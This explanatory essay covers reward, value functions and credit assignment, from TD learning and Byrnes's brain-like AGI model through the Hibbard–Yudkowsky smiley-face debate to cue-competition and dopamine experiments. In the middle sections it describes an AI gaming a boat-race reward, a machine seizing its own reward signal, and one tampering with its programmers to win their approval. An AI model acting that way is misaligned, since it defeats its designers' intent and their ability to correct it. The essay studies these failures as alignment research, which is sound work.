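# Which concept a learned value function comes to value when a hard-coded reward fires

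## From a hard-coded reward to a learned desire

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from a running numerical score, the reward. In the introduction to the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) single out two features of the problem. The learner has to discover by trial and error which actions bring reward, and the reward may come long after the action that produced it. The rule that turns events into reward is called the reward function. A programmer writes it for an artificial system, while an animal's genome builds something comparable, circuits that respond to sugar on the tongue or to an injury. In both cases the rule stays fixed while the learner changes, and it can respond only to what some fairly crude detector picks up.

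People seldom want something that crude from such a system. A programmer might want a machine that cares whether people are happy, but have only a smile detector to trigger the reward. The goals the machine ends up with then depend on how it learns from that reward. AI safety researchers worry about this learning process because a capable system would act on the goals it had acquired, even if it fully understood that its programmer had meant something else.

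### Reward, value and prediction error

A reward scores the present moment. To act with foresight, a learner also needs an estimate of the reward still to come, and this learned estimate is the value function. Sutton and Barto's lecture slides describe value systems as "hedonism with foresight" and illustrate them with a car whose engine is too weak to climb straight out of a valley. The reward is −1 at every time step until the car reaches the goal, whether the car is at the bottom of the valley or a metre short of the top, so it doesn't help the car choose between positions. The value function does, because after training it amounts to an estimate of the time remaining from each position and speed.

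How does a learner come by such estimates? It could wait for the final outcome and then correct every prediction it had made along the way. Temporal-difference learning corrects them sooner. The textbook's chapter on *Temporal-Difference Learning* has a commuter who leaves the office at six and expects to be home in 30 minutes. At 6:05 it starts to rain, and the commuter now expects another 35 minutes, 40 in all. Nobody has arrived anywhere yet, but the first guess already looks ten minutes too low, and a learner can adjust it on the spot. The size of the correction comes from the temporal-difference error:

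δ = r + γ·V(next) − V(now)

Here V(now) is the value the learner assigned to the situation it is leaving, V(next) is the value it assigns to the situation it has just entered, and r is any reward received in between. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The prediction error is δ (delta). If δ is positive, things have turned out better than predicted, and the learner raises V(now) by a fraction of δ called the learning rate. If δ is negative, the learner lowers V(now), and if δ is zero, it leaves V(now) unchanged.

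A jump in V(next) can make the error large even without a reward. *Lecture 10 Temporal difference learning* (Braun, 2021) therefore describes rising hopes as equivalent to rewards and falling hopes to punishments.

Neuroscientists took an interest in this equation because some dopamine neurons respond much as δ would. They still build on it, but they keep amending it because the match is imperfect. For example, Priestley and Akam (2026), in *Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control*, propose that estimates from a separate planning system feed into the target of the update (roughly, the V(next) side) but not into the prediction that the target corrects.

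### A learning part and a steering part

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has built an account of human motivation around this kind of learning. The account is his own synthesis of the neuroscience, and he wrote it with "brain-like" artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind. Such a system would have the full range of human abilities and would learn and think on the same principles as the brain, but nobody has built one. Byrnes expects AI developers to do so because he doubts that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will reach general intelligence. Many AI researchers disagree with him about language models, and if they are right, his account is less useful for AI safety.

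Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. One is the learning subsystem, which takes up more than 90 percent of the volume and includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, an essay revised in 2026, he compares this subsystem to a neural network with random initial weights, whose outputs are useless until training improves them. He distinguishes this from a blank slate because, on his view, the genome supplies the learning algorithms, the large-scale wiring and settings such as learning rates, while experience supplies the content. Most of that content is a world-model, which represents how things are and what will happen next. The learner builds it mainly by predicting sensory inputs and correcting the model when the predictions are wrong. The entries in the world-model are concepts, such as "grass", "standing up" and "my boss".

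The remaining tenth, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem. It works from birth, is mostly hard-wired, and issues the rewards. It also processes sensory input itself. For instance, a mouse has a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, which often means a bird, and makes the mouse run. Byrnes argues that the genome could not have run this reflex through the visual cortex. The cortex may well learn to represent looming birds, but which neurons do so depends on the individual's history, so the genome cannot specify in advance which ones to connect to the reflex.

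The same difficulty arises with any abstract concept. Valuing "having many descendants" for its own sake would have been a considerable evolutionary advantage, but the genome cannot specify which neurons will come to represent that concept, and some people never form it. A programmer who wants a brain-like machine to care about curing Alzheimer's disease faces the same problem. The relevant concept is somewhere in an enormous unlabelled data structure that no human wrote or, early in training, does not exist yet.

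Byrnes proposes that brains solve this with a set of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each takes whatever is active in the world-model as input and learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem, such as salivation, goosebumps or tears. The value function is the Thought Assessor that predicts how good or bad things will turn out overall.

Another researcher, writing sympathetically in the magazine Asterisk, calls Byrnes's theory "far from validated in its details" and thinks that testing it properly would take very large brain-mapping projects. As evidence for the theory, the same writer cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain, which found a disproportionate share of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution had put its special-purpose machinery there, but the finding is also compatible with theories that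 allow for innate machinery in the cortex as well. Byrnes lists the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker among those who would reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, and says he is unsure how far his view departs from the mainstream.

The dispute matters less for machines. If the cortex had some built-in concepts, it would be easier for the genome to attach rewards to them, but a network that starts from random weights would still have no built-in concepts.

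### The first bite

Byrnes's running example is prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake. In the example, he ate his first slice two years ago. Just before the first bite, he would have said the cake was going to be delicious, but he had no visceral expectation that it would be. His value function had no experience with this cake, so it predicted something mildly pleasant.

Then he took the bite. Taste signals went to the cortex, where they became part of his experience of the cake, and to the brainstem, where hard-wired circuits responded with salivation, a change in heart rate and a strong reward. The prediction had been too low, and the error adjusted the predictors so that the thought active in his world-model at that instant, something like "myself eating prinsesstårta", would produce a higher estimate next time. A brainstem circuit that does not represent cake had made a learned concept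 attractive. Byrnes calls this step credit assignment, the process by which a reward changes the value attached to some concepts and not to others.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the approaching fork had a value of 2 and the bite brought a reward of 10. No further reward was expected, so V(next) was 0 and δ = 10 + 0 − 2 = 8. With a learning rate of one half, the value of the approaching fork rises from 2 to 6. At the next party someone opens a cake box, which has a value of 0 so far. No reward arrives, but the fork comes into view with its value of 6. Ignoring the discount, δ = 0 + 6 − 0 = 6, and the value of opening the box rises to 3.

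Byrnes calculates that if value could only move backwards in this way, in steps of 0.3 seconds, a person would need to take roughly ten million holidays before learning to plan one a month ahead. He suggests that people can plan this far ahead because many concepts stay active for a long time. For example, the thought "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus to the restaurant and still active at the first mouthful, so a single reward can raise the value of a thought that first occurred much earlier.

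In Byrnes's account of the later planning, an idle thought about the cake is slightly appealing, a possible plan to get some is more appealing, a decision to ring the bakery is more appealing still, and the loaded fork is the most appealing. This is because, over a lifetime, each of these kinds of thought has tended to lead to the next. The brain keeps thoughts of high value and drops thoughts of low value, so thinking moves from the daydream towards the phone call. Byrnes admits that he has no rigorous model of this step. He rewrote it in January 2026 after a reader pointed out a flaw. A vivid fantasy of eating the cake activates the cake concept far more strongly than looking up the nearest cash machine does, but looking up the cash machine is what gets a person fed. Byrnes's answer is that the brain has some signal, which he does not identify, that separates workable plans from fantasies,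 and that the value function learns early in life to use it.

### What can be wanted, and what judges a plan

If value attaches to concepts, a learner can want only what its world-model already represents. Byrnes gives the example of a pattern in sensory input that a person has never noticed or conceived of. The person might find the pattern very rewarding when they encounter it, but until then they cannot like it, long for it or plan to bring it about, because they have no concept for the liking to attach to. So when a reward fires on something the learner has no concept of, the credit goes to whichever concepts it does have.

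A second consequence is that the value function has to evaluate a plan before the reward function can score its real consequences. It relies on whatever it has learned from past credit assignment. Byrnes gives the example of cocaine, which he has never taken. He is quite sure it would produce intense feelings, but the thought of taking it leaves him more or less indifferent. His world-model accurately predicts a large reward, but his value function, which drives his motivation, has never been updated by that reward. People become addicted by taking cocaine rather than by reading about it because taking it triggers the reward that updates the value function.

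The brain's case is more complicated because, in Byrnes's account, the steering subsystem can overrule the value function. For example, someone who feels sick may find it faintly disgusting to order a cake for next week, although the nausea will be long gone by then. But here too the hard-wired circuits are reacting to a learned prediction, "this leads to eating", and have no independent information about next week.

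The reward function therefore shapes what a learner wants only through the updates it has already caused. Even if someone designed the reward function carefully, the learner will still evaluate a new plan using whichever concepts those updates credited for the reward.

### Two ways to end up with the wrong goal

A designer's intention can therefore get lost in two places. Byrnes calls these failures outer and inner misalignment in *The technical alignment problem*, another of his 2026 revisions, and notes that other researchers call them specification gaming and goal misgeneralization.

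Specification gaming means getting high reward in a way the designer did not want, because the reward function is flawed. The standard example is an AI system that played the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*. The designers wanted the boat to follow the course, but they rewarded it for points, and it collected more of them by spinning in circles than it would have by racing. The learning itself worked well, since the system found behavior that the reward function did reward. The remedy Byrnes mentions is to change what gets rewarded, either by rewarding waypoints along the course or by removing the point-scoring blocks from the game.

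In goal misgeneralization, the reward function is correct, but the learner comes to value or shun the wrong thing. Byrnes gives a human example. Tessa punches someone in the stomach, and the victim mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa. From then on, the victim feels nervous around Jessa and at ease around Tessa. The reward function worked correctly, because being punched is bad and the pain circuits registered it as bad. But the victim learned an aversion to the concept of Jessa instead of the concept of Tessa, and no improvement to the pain circuits would have prevented that.

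The victim in this story made an identifiable mistake, but often there is none. Byrnes's first approximation to credit assignment is that whatever thought is active when the reward arrives gets the credit, and a thought is made of many concepts. At the first bite of cake, "eating prinsesstårta" was active, but so, presumably, were "something sweet", "marzipan", "a birthday" and "the friend who baked this". The simplest kind of value function adds up a weight for each active concept, so one positive error raises all of those weights together. Brains and some algorithms also keep an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent activity, so concepts from a little earlier get credit too. Any of these concepts could have explained the pleasure, but which one gains the value affects what the person does next, such as ringing the bakery, buying a bag of sugar or visiting the friend.

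## The reward for smiles and three ways it can fail

AI researchers discussed this problem long before Byrnes's cake example, using smiles as their example. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001) wanted to protect people from machines far more intelligent than they are. He distrusted rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are always ambiguous and he could imagine "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He proposed instead to give the machines an emotion, unconditional love for all humans. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the trained recognizer into more intelligent machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were unhappy. The recognizer would be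 learned, but once installed it would work as a fixed reward function.

Hibbard saw some of the dangers. He warned that if a machine valued only average happiness, the deaths of unhappy people might reinforce its behavior. He wanted it to value each person, as a mother values each of her children.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the proposal would end in disaster. In a book chapter he circulated in draft in 2006, he asked whether a network trained to recognize smiling faces would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class. If so, a superintelligent machine with that network hard-wired into it might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused him of preferring drama to reason, and the two debated the issue on several mailing lists that June.

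### Three faults that need different repairs

The smiley-face example combines three faults. One is a detector error, in which the reward function fires on something other than a happy person, perhaps a drawing of a smile or a miserable person's forced smile. A learner that comes to value exactly what the detector responds to will value drawings or forced smiles. This is specification gaming, and a better detector would fix it.

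In a credit error, the detector makes no mistakes, and every reward in training arrives when somebody is happy. But that person is also smiling, so "smile" and "happy person" are both active in the world-model, and the value function assigns the credit to "smile". This is goal misgeneralization, like the fear of the wrong twin in Byrnes's example. A more accurate detector would not help if it fired on the same occasions.

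A credit error can sometimes correct itself. Suppose "smile" has a value of 6 and the machine forces a smile onto an unhappy person. An accurate detector gives no reward, so the prediction error is −6, and with a learning rate of one half the value of "smile" falls to 3. But the machine has to act on the wrong value before it can unlearn it, so the correction helps only if the machine is still learning and its first mistakes are tolerable.

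The remaining failure is reward-seeking, in which the learner comes to value the reward itself. Such a learner would have little reason to make smiley faces if it could reach the circuit that carries the reward signal and hold the signal at its maximum.

### What Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about

Hibbard was thinking of detector errors. In the first of his emails, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), he wrote that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, machines will recognize human expressions more accurately than people do, and tiny pictures of smiley faces will not fool them. In his public reply, he added that Yudkowsky's scenario contradicts itself, because the machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but cannot tell a smiley face from a human face.

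This charge is weaker than it looks. Hibbard explains in the same reply that reinforcement learning separates a system's motives from its means of achieving them, so a system can become highly capable while its motives stay crude. His 2001 design makes this likely, since engineers train the recognizer in "relatively simple machines" and then freeze it. By June 2006, Hibbard had told Yudkowsky that he repudiated the hard-wiring.

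Yudkowsky (2006) objected under the same subject line, "The AI *is* the code." He meant that the machine contains no separate mind that could inspect the detector and reject it as faulty. While the machine is weak, it cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody can mark them as mistakes. By the time it can make them, it is too powerful to correct.

In his email of 12 June, Yudkowsky wrote that discriminating between two things is different from classifying them. Any program can discriminate between a smiley face and a photograph of a person because the pixels differ, but nothing in either picture determines whether both count as positive examples.

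Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories* (2008), illustrates this with a story that he admits may not be true. Army researchers collect 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train a neural network on half the photographs, and it sorts the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then finds that it does no better than chance on new photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. The network's mistake sounds stupid only because we know what the researchers wanted. Yudkowsky had pointed out to Hibbard that they could have used the same photographs to train a weather detector, in which case learning to recognize tanks would have been the mistake.

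He backs this up by counting. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways of sorting them into positive and negative. With only two pixels, there are four possible images and 16 ways of sorting them. Labelling three of the images rules out 14 of those ways, and the remaining two differ on the fourth image. Labels alone can't settle an unlabelled case, so the learner has to rely on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to prefer some generalizations over others.

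Yudkowsky made this argument about the recognizer, so he too began with detector errors. But it applies just as well to credit errors, because a value function also generalizes from labelled examples, with rewards as the labels. A long record of rewards for happy, smiling people fits "smile" as well as it fits "happy person". We can't predict from this argument which concept a particular learner will pick, because counting the possible concepts doesn't show how likely the learner is to pick each one.

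Hibbard's email of 15 June contains a better reply than the charge of contradiction. People agree closely about what counts as a human, and they rely on such agreement to understand one another. Hibbard argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify as people do if its classifications are rewarded for agreeing with theirs. He had proposed something like this in 2004. One set of learning processes would learn to recognize people and their happiness, and would be rewarded when people agreed with its classifications. Another set would learn how to behave, and would be rewarded for the happiness that the first set recognized.

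Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. He thought the new machine might mass-produce easily made objects that it classed together with programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" This would be another detector error, with agreement in place of smiles. The revision still helps, because people could keep correcting the recognizer as odd cases turned up. But that would be enough only if the odd cases turned up while people could still correct the machine.

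### Knowing the difference and caring about it

Yudkowsky's essay predicts disaster even if Hibbard gets a perfect recognizer for smiles, one that accepts exactly the facial expressions he would call smiles. The machine would seem to work well while it was weak, because it could get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it was powerful enough, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile" and start making copies.

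Such a machine's world-model could contain the concepts of smiles and happiness and accurately represent how they differ, while its value function attached value only to smiles. Knowing the difference would even help the machine get smiles without making anyone happy. Yudkowsky was describing a machine hard-wired for smiles, which makes this a detector error, but a credit error could also lead a machine to value only smiles.

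Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, traces the point to David Hume, who noticed a gap between statements about what is and statements about what ought to be. In modern terms, an agent's goals contain information that its beliefs do not. Byrnes's indifference to cocaine is an example of this gap.

This gap is easy to miss in everyday life. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) gives the example of asking a friend for coffee. The friend won't bring back a bag of raw beans or a cup snatched from a stranger, although you never ruled these out. The friend has to guess what you meant and be willing to act on the guess. We rarely notice the willingness because friends usually have it.

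Hibbard's *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* describes consciousness as a simulator for solving the credit assignment problem over time, which means working out which earlier behavior led to a reward. But a machine could know exactly which of its actions had led to a happy, smiling person without having learned whether to value the smile or the happiness.

### Loosemore's objection

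Richard Loosemore sided with Hibbard eight years after the emails. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he argues that a machine intelligent enough to be unstoppable would know that its concepts are vague and its reasoning fallible. If its programmers protested that they had not meant smiley faces, it would have to seriously consider that it had made a mistake. He thinks the disaster stories work only if the machine treats its own conclusions as beyond question, an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.

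Loosemore treats the pursuit of smiley faces as the machine's conclusion about what its programmers wanted. If it were, the programmers' protests would be excellent evidence against it. But a value function that rates smiles highly is not a conclusion about the programmers. The machine could recognize that it acquired this value through somebody's mistake and still pursue smiles. MIRI's 2017 research agenda makes a similar point about people, who do not reject contraception when they learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

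Loosemore's suggestion about checking is harder to dismiss. He would add code that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. He notes that Yudkowsky called such a check an extremely good idea, but then worried that a machine built to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to consult its programmers before acting would rewire them first. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, he accuses Yudkowsky of assuming that efficiency outranks every other directive.

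I think each man accurately describes a different machine. A machine that wants its programmers to be satisfied has a reason to tamper with them, while one firmly committed to asking first does not. Building the second machine by reward would still be difficult, because a reward for asking and then hearing "yes" could teach the learner to value the "yes".

Loosemore also doubts that an intelligent machine would have one explicit goal. He expects its motivation to come from many weak constraints acting together, as he believes it does in people. If rewards had attached value to laughter, relaxed voices and friendly conversation as well as to smiles, a galaxy of smiley faces would provide very little of what the machine valued. The machine might still value the wrong mixture of things, but a credit error would be less likely to cause such a crude failure.

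### Does deep learning settle the dispute?

Now that large language models can discuss happiness sensibly, some readers have gone back to these old arguments to ask who was right. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, distinguishes between a machine understanding human values, specifying them in a form that people can use, and caring about them. He accepts that MIRI never expected understanding to be the obstacle. But he recalls its researchers saying that specification would be hard, and he argues that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released that year, comes close to achieving it. When asked, GPT-4 could say which outcomes were good or bad about as reliably as an ordinary person, though Barnett does not argue that it cares about the good ones.

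Yudkowsky denies that he made a prediction that has since failed. In a note added in 2024 to his older essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he says he never thought superintelligences would find human values hard to understand or predict. He writes that the complexity of those values matters because it affects what a machine would have to want.

The documents support him on understanding. In June 2006 he had already told Hibbard that a superintelligence could tell smiley faces from human smiles. But they also partly support Barnett. *Magical Categories* describes the real problem as one of communication, because no training data can fully convey the boundaries of a category such as "good". The essay also ridicules the idea of training a neural network to play chess from winning and losing sequences of moves. Neural networks trained on chess now play extremely well, and language models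 apply the category "happy person" sensibly in most cases people give them.

The evidence on detector errors now supports Hibbard's position more than it once did. A designer today could replace the smile detector with a model that can distinguish a smiley face from a happy person. The problem is therefore smaller, but a powerful learner might still search for unusual inputs that the model misclassifies.

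The evidence on credit errors is less direct. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, agrees that a system can know what "honesty" means without being motivated by it. But language models learn such concepts from human writing early in their development, and he thinks this makes the concepts more likely to shape their motives. Natural selection could not work this way with genetic fitness, because nobody had the concept until recently. His argument fits the rule that value can attach only to concepts the learner already has. If "happy person" is in the world-model when the reward arrives, it can receive credit, but so can "smile", so we still need an argument that learners favor the concept people meant.

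Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, grants that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it, but given its behavior, he finds it more plausible that its training simply generalized well. Yudkowsky's machine also behaves well while it is weak, however, so good behavior fits both accounts. Carlsmith fairly complains that some people treat every episode of bad behavior as evidence that alignment is hard but learn nothing from good behavior. A system that valued something as crude as smiles would probably have shown it in some of the many unfamiliar situations that users have put it in. The good behavior therefore counts against crude credit errors. It is much weaker evidence against a proxy that would diverge from the intended concept only once a system was far more powerful.

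## Cue competition: how concepts present together divide the credit

Whether "smile" or "happy person" gets the credit for a reward depends partly on how the two concepts compete for it. Psychologists have studied such competition since the 1920s in conditioning experiments, where a cue such as a tone or a light comes before an outcome such as food or a shock, and the animal gradually learns to respond to the cue. Two cues that always appear together are like "smile" and "happy person". Both predict the outcome perfectly, so the experimenter can't tell from the animal's behavior in training which of them it has learned about, and has to test each cue alone to find out.

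### Overshadowing

In *Conditioned Reflexes*, Pavlov (1927) describes an experiment in which his colleague Palladin touched and chilled a dog's skin at the same time, then gave the dog acid, which makes dogs salivate. After training, the dog salivated at the touch alone but not at the cold alone. Another colleague, Zeliony, signaled food with a muffled tone and three electric lamps presented together. The tone alone then caused salivation, but the lamps alone did not. Pavlov wrote that one cue overshadowed the other, and psychologists still call the effect overshadowing.

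Pavlov notes that either cue could easily become effective if the experimenters trained it separately, so the dogs could feel the cold and see the lamps. He attributed the effect to the cues' difference in strength. When Zeliony signaled food with a whistle and an equally loud tone together, each alone later produced 19 drops of saliva in a minute. When he combined the same whistle with a weaker tone, the whistle alone produced seven drops in half a minute and the tone alone produced one.

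The weak cue still contributes something. In another of Palladin's experiments, the strong cue sometimes came alone with no outcome, while the outcome continued to follow the pair. The strong cue alone lost its effect completely, yet the pair remained as effective as before.

### Blocking

These results might depend only on which cue is more intense. *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (Kamin, 1967; published in 1969) showed that an animal's history also matters.

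Kamin's rats pressed a bar for food. From time to time, a noise, a light or both came on for three minutes and ended with a half-second electric shock. A frightened rat stops pressing, so Kamin measured fear by dividing the number of presses during the cue by the total number during the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of .50 means the cue made no difference, and a ratio near 0 means the rat almost stopped pressing during the cue. At the end, Kamin tested every rat with the light alone.

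| First stage | Second stage | Median ratio for the light alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 trials with light and noise | .05 |
| 16 trials with noise | 8 trials with light and noise | .45 |
| 24 trials with noise | None | .44 |
| 8 trials with light and noise | 16 trials with noise | .25 |

The rats in the first two rows had experienced the same eight pairings of the light with a shock. Those that met both cues together from the start became very afraid of the light, while those that had already learned to fear the noise hardly reacted to the light. They reacted no more than the rats in the third row, for which the light had never come before a shock. The rats in the last row had the same training as those in the second, but in the opposite order, and they did fear the light, so the total amount of training can't explain the difference. Their fear had faded somewhat because four days passed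 between their last trial with the light and the test. Kamin called the effect blocking, and he found it again when he swapped the roles of the light and the noise.

Kamin's data showed that the rats noticed the light, which ruled out his first idea, that the noise absorbed them too fully for them to notice it. In 153 rats, the median ratio rose from .02 on the last trial with the noise alone to .15 when the light first joined it, before the shock that ended the trial. When Kamin left out the shock on the trials with both cues, rats began treating the pair as safer than the noise after a single such trial. They could therefore use the light when it added new information.

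Kamin concluded that an animal learns about the cues before a shock only if the shock surprises it. If so, a sudden increase in the shock should restore the learning. He raised the current from 1 to 4 milliamperes when he introduced the light, and the ratio for the light fell to .14. Rats that received the stronger shock from the beginning still showed blocking, with a ratio of .36, so the increase, rather than the strength of the shock, restored the learning. Psychologists call this effect unblocking.

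Blocking was not quite complete. When Kamin then trained rats with the light alone, blocked rats learned to fear it slightly faster than rats that had never seen it. This advantage was the same whether the blocked rats had experienced the light and noise together once or eight times. They had apparently learned a little about the light on the first trial, when its newness made them less sure of the shock, and nothing on the next seven.

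Kamin suspected that overshadowing is a fast form of blocking, in which the animal learns about the stronger cue first and the outcome is then no longer surprising enough to teach it about the weaker one. He tested this on untrained rats, because some of Pavlov's dogs had already learned about the stronger cue in earlier experiments. After training with a light and a faint noise, the rats feared the light (.03) but hardly feared the noise (.42). Kamin then repeated the experiment with the stronger shock, which makes rats learn quickly about any cue, and they feared both. If the light had kept the rats from noticing the faint noise, a stronger shock would not have helped.

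### One prediction error for all the cues

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned Kamin's idea about surprise into an equation. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, consider it by far the most influential of the learning models from that period. The rule is:

ΔV_i = α_i · β · (λ − ΣV)

Here ΔV_i is the change in the value of cue i after one trial. λ (lambda) is the value the outcome can support, which for a reward we can take to be its size, and ΣV is the sum of the values of all the cues present. The bracketed term, λ − ΣV, is the prediction error. α_i (alpha) is the cue's salience, or how strongly it registers with the learner, and β (beta) is a learning rate that depends on the outcome.

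In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, cues presented together compete because they share one error, λ minus the sum of their values. Once those values add up to λ, none of the cues can gain any more. If each cue had its own error, λ − V_i, every cue that regularly came before the reward would eventually reach λ, and no cue would affect any other.

Engineers already had this rule. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published it in 1960 as a way of training simple networks. Take a network that predicts the reward by multiplying each input x_i by a weight w_i and adding up the results. Its squared error is ½(λ − Σw_i·x_i)², and the standard way to reduce it is to move each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it fastest. Calculus gives the step as:

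Δw_i = η · x_i · (λ − Σw_i·x_i)

where η (eta) is the learning rate. Each input contributes V_i = w_i·x_i to the prediction, so its contribution changes by η·x_i²·(λ − ΣV). This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with η in the role of β and x_i² in the role of salience. A concept that is twice as active as another is therefore four times as salient. Temporal-difference learning applies the same kind of correction from moment to moment, with r + γ·V(next) in place of λ.

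Suppose that "smile" has a salience of 0.4 and "happiness" a salience of 0.1, that β and λ are both 1, and that every reward arrives when a happy person is smiling. On the first trial both values are 0 and the error is 1, so "smile" rises to 0.4 and "happiness" to 0.1. The second error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which raises them to 0.6 and 0.15. The third is 0.25, which raises them to 0.7 and 0.175. The error keeps halving, and the values settle at 0.8 and 0.2. If "happiness" had been the only concept present before each reward, its value would have eventually reached 1, so "smile" has overshadowed it.

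The difference would begin to matter once smiles and happiness stopped occurring together. The learner would give a forced smile a value of 0.8 and a happy person with a straight face a value of 0.2. It would still prefer a happy person who smiles, at 1, to one forced smile. But if values add up across people, two forced smiles would total 1.6, so the learner would prefer them to one happy person who smiles.

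If "smile" has already reached 1 when the learner first forms the concept "happiness", the error is 0, so "happiness" stays at 0 however many rewards follow, as in Kamin's blocking experiments with rats. If "smile" had reached only 0.9, the two concepts would again divide the remaining 0.1 four to one, so "smile" would end at 0.98 and "happiness" at 0.02.

Byrnes describes credit assignment as having a "Finders Keepers" characteristic. The first good predictor the brain finds removes the error, so it keeps the credit even if an equally good predictor turns up later. He thinks this is related to blocking, and the same arithmetic could explain both. This is a problem for abstract goals, because a learner that builds its world-model from experience will probably form a concept of smiling faces before a concept of other people's happiness. If the rewards start early, "smile" may already have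 all the value by the time the learner forms the concept "happiness".

As with Yudkowsky's labelled pictures, the rewards alone don't determine the two values, because any pair that adds up to 1 predicts the rewards perfectly. The saliences and starting values determine which pair the learner ends up with.

A larger reward wouldn't fix this. If the reward doubles to 2 just as "happiness" joins a "smile" that has reached 1, the new error of 1 adds only 0.2 to "happiness" and raises "smile" to 1.8. Unrewarded smiles, like the forced smile in the earlier example, would help. Each would lower the value of "smile", leaving an error that would raise the value of "happiness" the next time a happy person smiled. This fits Byrnes's remark that a better predictor can still displace the first one. The same process would explain how Palladin's strong cue lost its effect while the pair kept it.

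Dudhabhate and Costa point out that the rule doesn't represent time within a trial. It also fails to explain latent inhibition, in which an animal is slow to learn about a cue that it has often met without any outcome. The rule is harder to apply to concepts because nobody has measured the salience of "happiness" in a world-model, whereas an experimenter can adjust the salience of a noise by changing its volume. The 0.4 and 0.1 in the example are invented.

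### Dopamine and blocked learning

If brains learn from a shared prediction error, dopamine is the leading candidate for the signal that carries it. Blocking is a good test because the blocked cue and the control cue precede the reward equally often and differ only in how surprising the reward is. In 2001 Pascale Waelti, Anthony Dickinson and Wolfram Schultz adapted Kamin's design for monkeys, recording from dopamine neurons as the animals learned that certain pictures were followed by juice. The monkeys later licked in anticipation when they saw the control picture but much less when they saw the blocked one, and the neurons' responses differed in the same way. When juice followed the blocked picture on its own, the neurons fired as they do for an unexpected reward.

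In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether dopamine causes the learning, which recordings can't establish. They used optogenetics, a technique that uses light to switch genetically modified neurons on or off, to activate rats' dopamine neurons when a fully predicted reward arrived. The rats learned about the redundant cue, so the artificial error had the same effect as Kamin's stronger shock. Dudhabhate and Costa call the study an "instant classic" because it confirmed a central prediction of the theory.

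Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*, tested whether the stimulation could have unblocked the cue as an extra reward, without imitating an error signal. They stimulated the neurons 20 times per second, close to the natural rate of an error signal, and checked whether rats would work for it. Rats pressed a lever for the stimulation when one press was enough, but largely gave up when it took several, though they kept pressing for food. The same stimulation unblocked a redundant sound in a separate group of nine rats, so it worked as a teaching signal despite being a weak reward.

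When the experimenters used a drug to put the rats off the food that had followed the unblocked sound, the rats responded less to the sound. The stimulation must therefore have helped them learn which food the sound predicted, not just that the sound was good. In the terms used for a brain-like machine, the stimulation had updated the world-model, and perhaps the value function only indirectly. If dopamine errors drive both kinds of learning, the learner may neither value a blocked concept nor fully register what it predicts. This evidence is limited, however, because it comes from only nine rats, and the difference between the unblocked sound and the control sound was barely significant (p = 0.047).

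Later recordings also make it harder to speak of a single dopamine signal. Dudhabhate and Costa report that dopamine neurons that project to different brain areas behave differently, and many don't seem to carry a reward prediction error at all.

### Same reward function, different cues

Group averages can hide the fact that individual animals learn different things. Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, trained 40 mice for weeks on one unchanging task. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to move it to the middle. The mouse got a drop of water for a correct choice. On some trials no pattern appeared, and the mouse had an even chance of getting water whichever way it turned the wheel. Thirty of the mice learned to choose correctly at least 70 percent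 of the time.

Some of these mice used both patterns, and others used only one. A mouse that used only one might choose "right" when it saw a pattern on the right and "left" at all other times, treating a pattern on the left the same as a blank screen. Since only one pattern appeared at a time, this worked about as well as using both, so counting correct choices would not reveal which strategy a mouse used.

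A mouse's behavior in the first few days predicted which pattern it would rely on weeks later. At first the mice ignored the patterns, but many developed a preference for one side, probably partly because of something like handedness and partly because chance had brought them more water on that side. A mouse that kept choosing "right" had many opportunities to learn that this brought water when there was a pattern on the right. It then began to choose "left" when that pattern was missing, so it succeeded without learning anything about the pattern on the left. All the mice had the same reward function, but small early differences in the sequence of rewards each one experienced had lasting effects.

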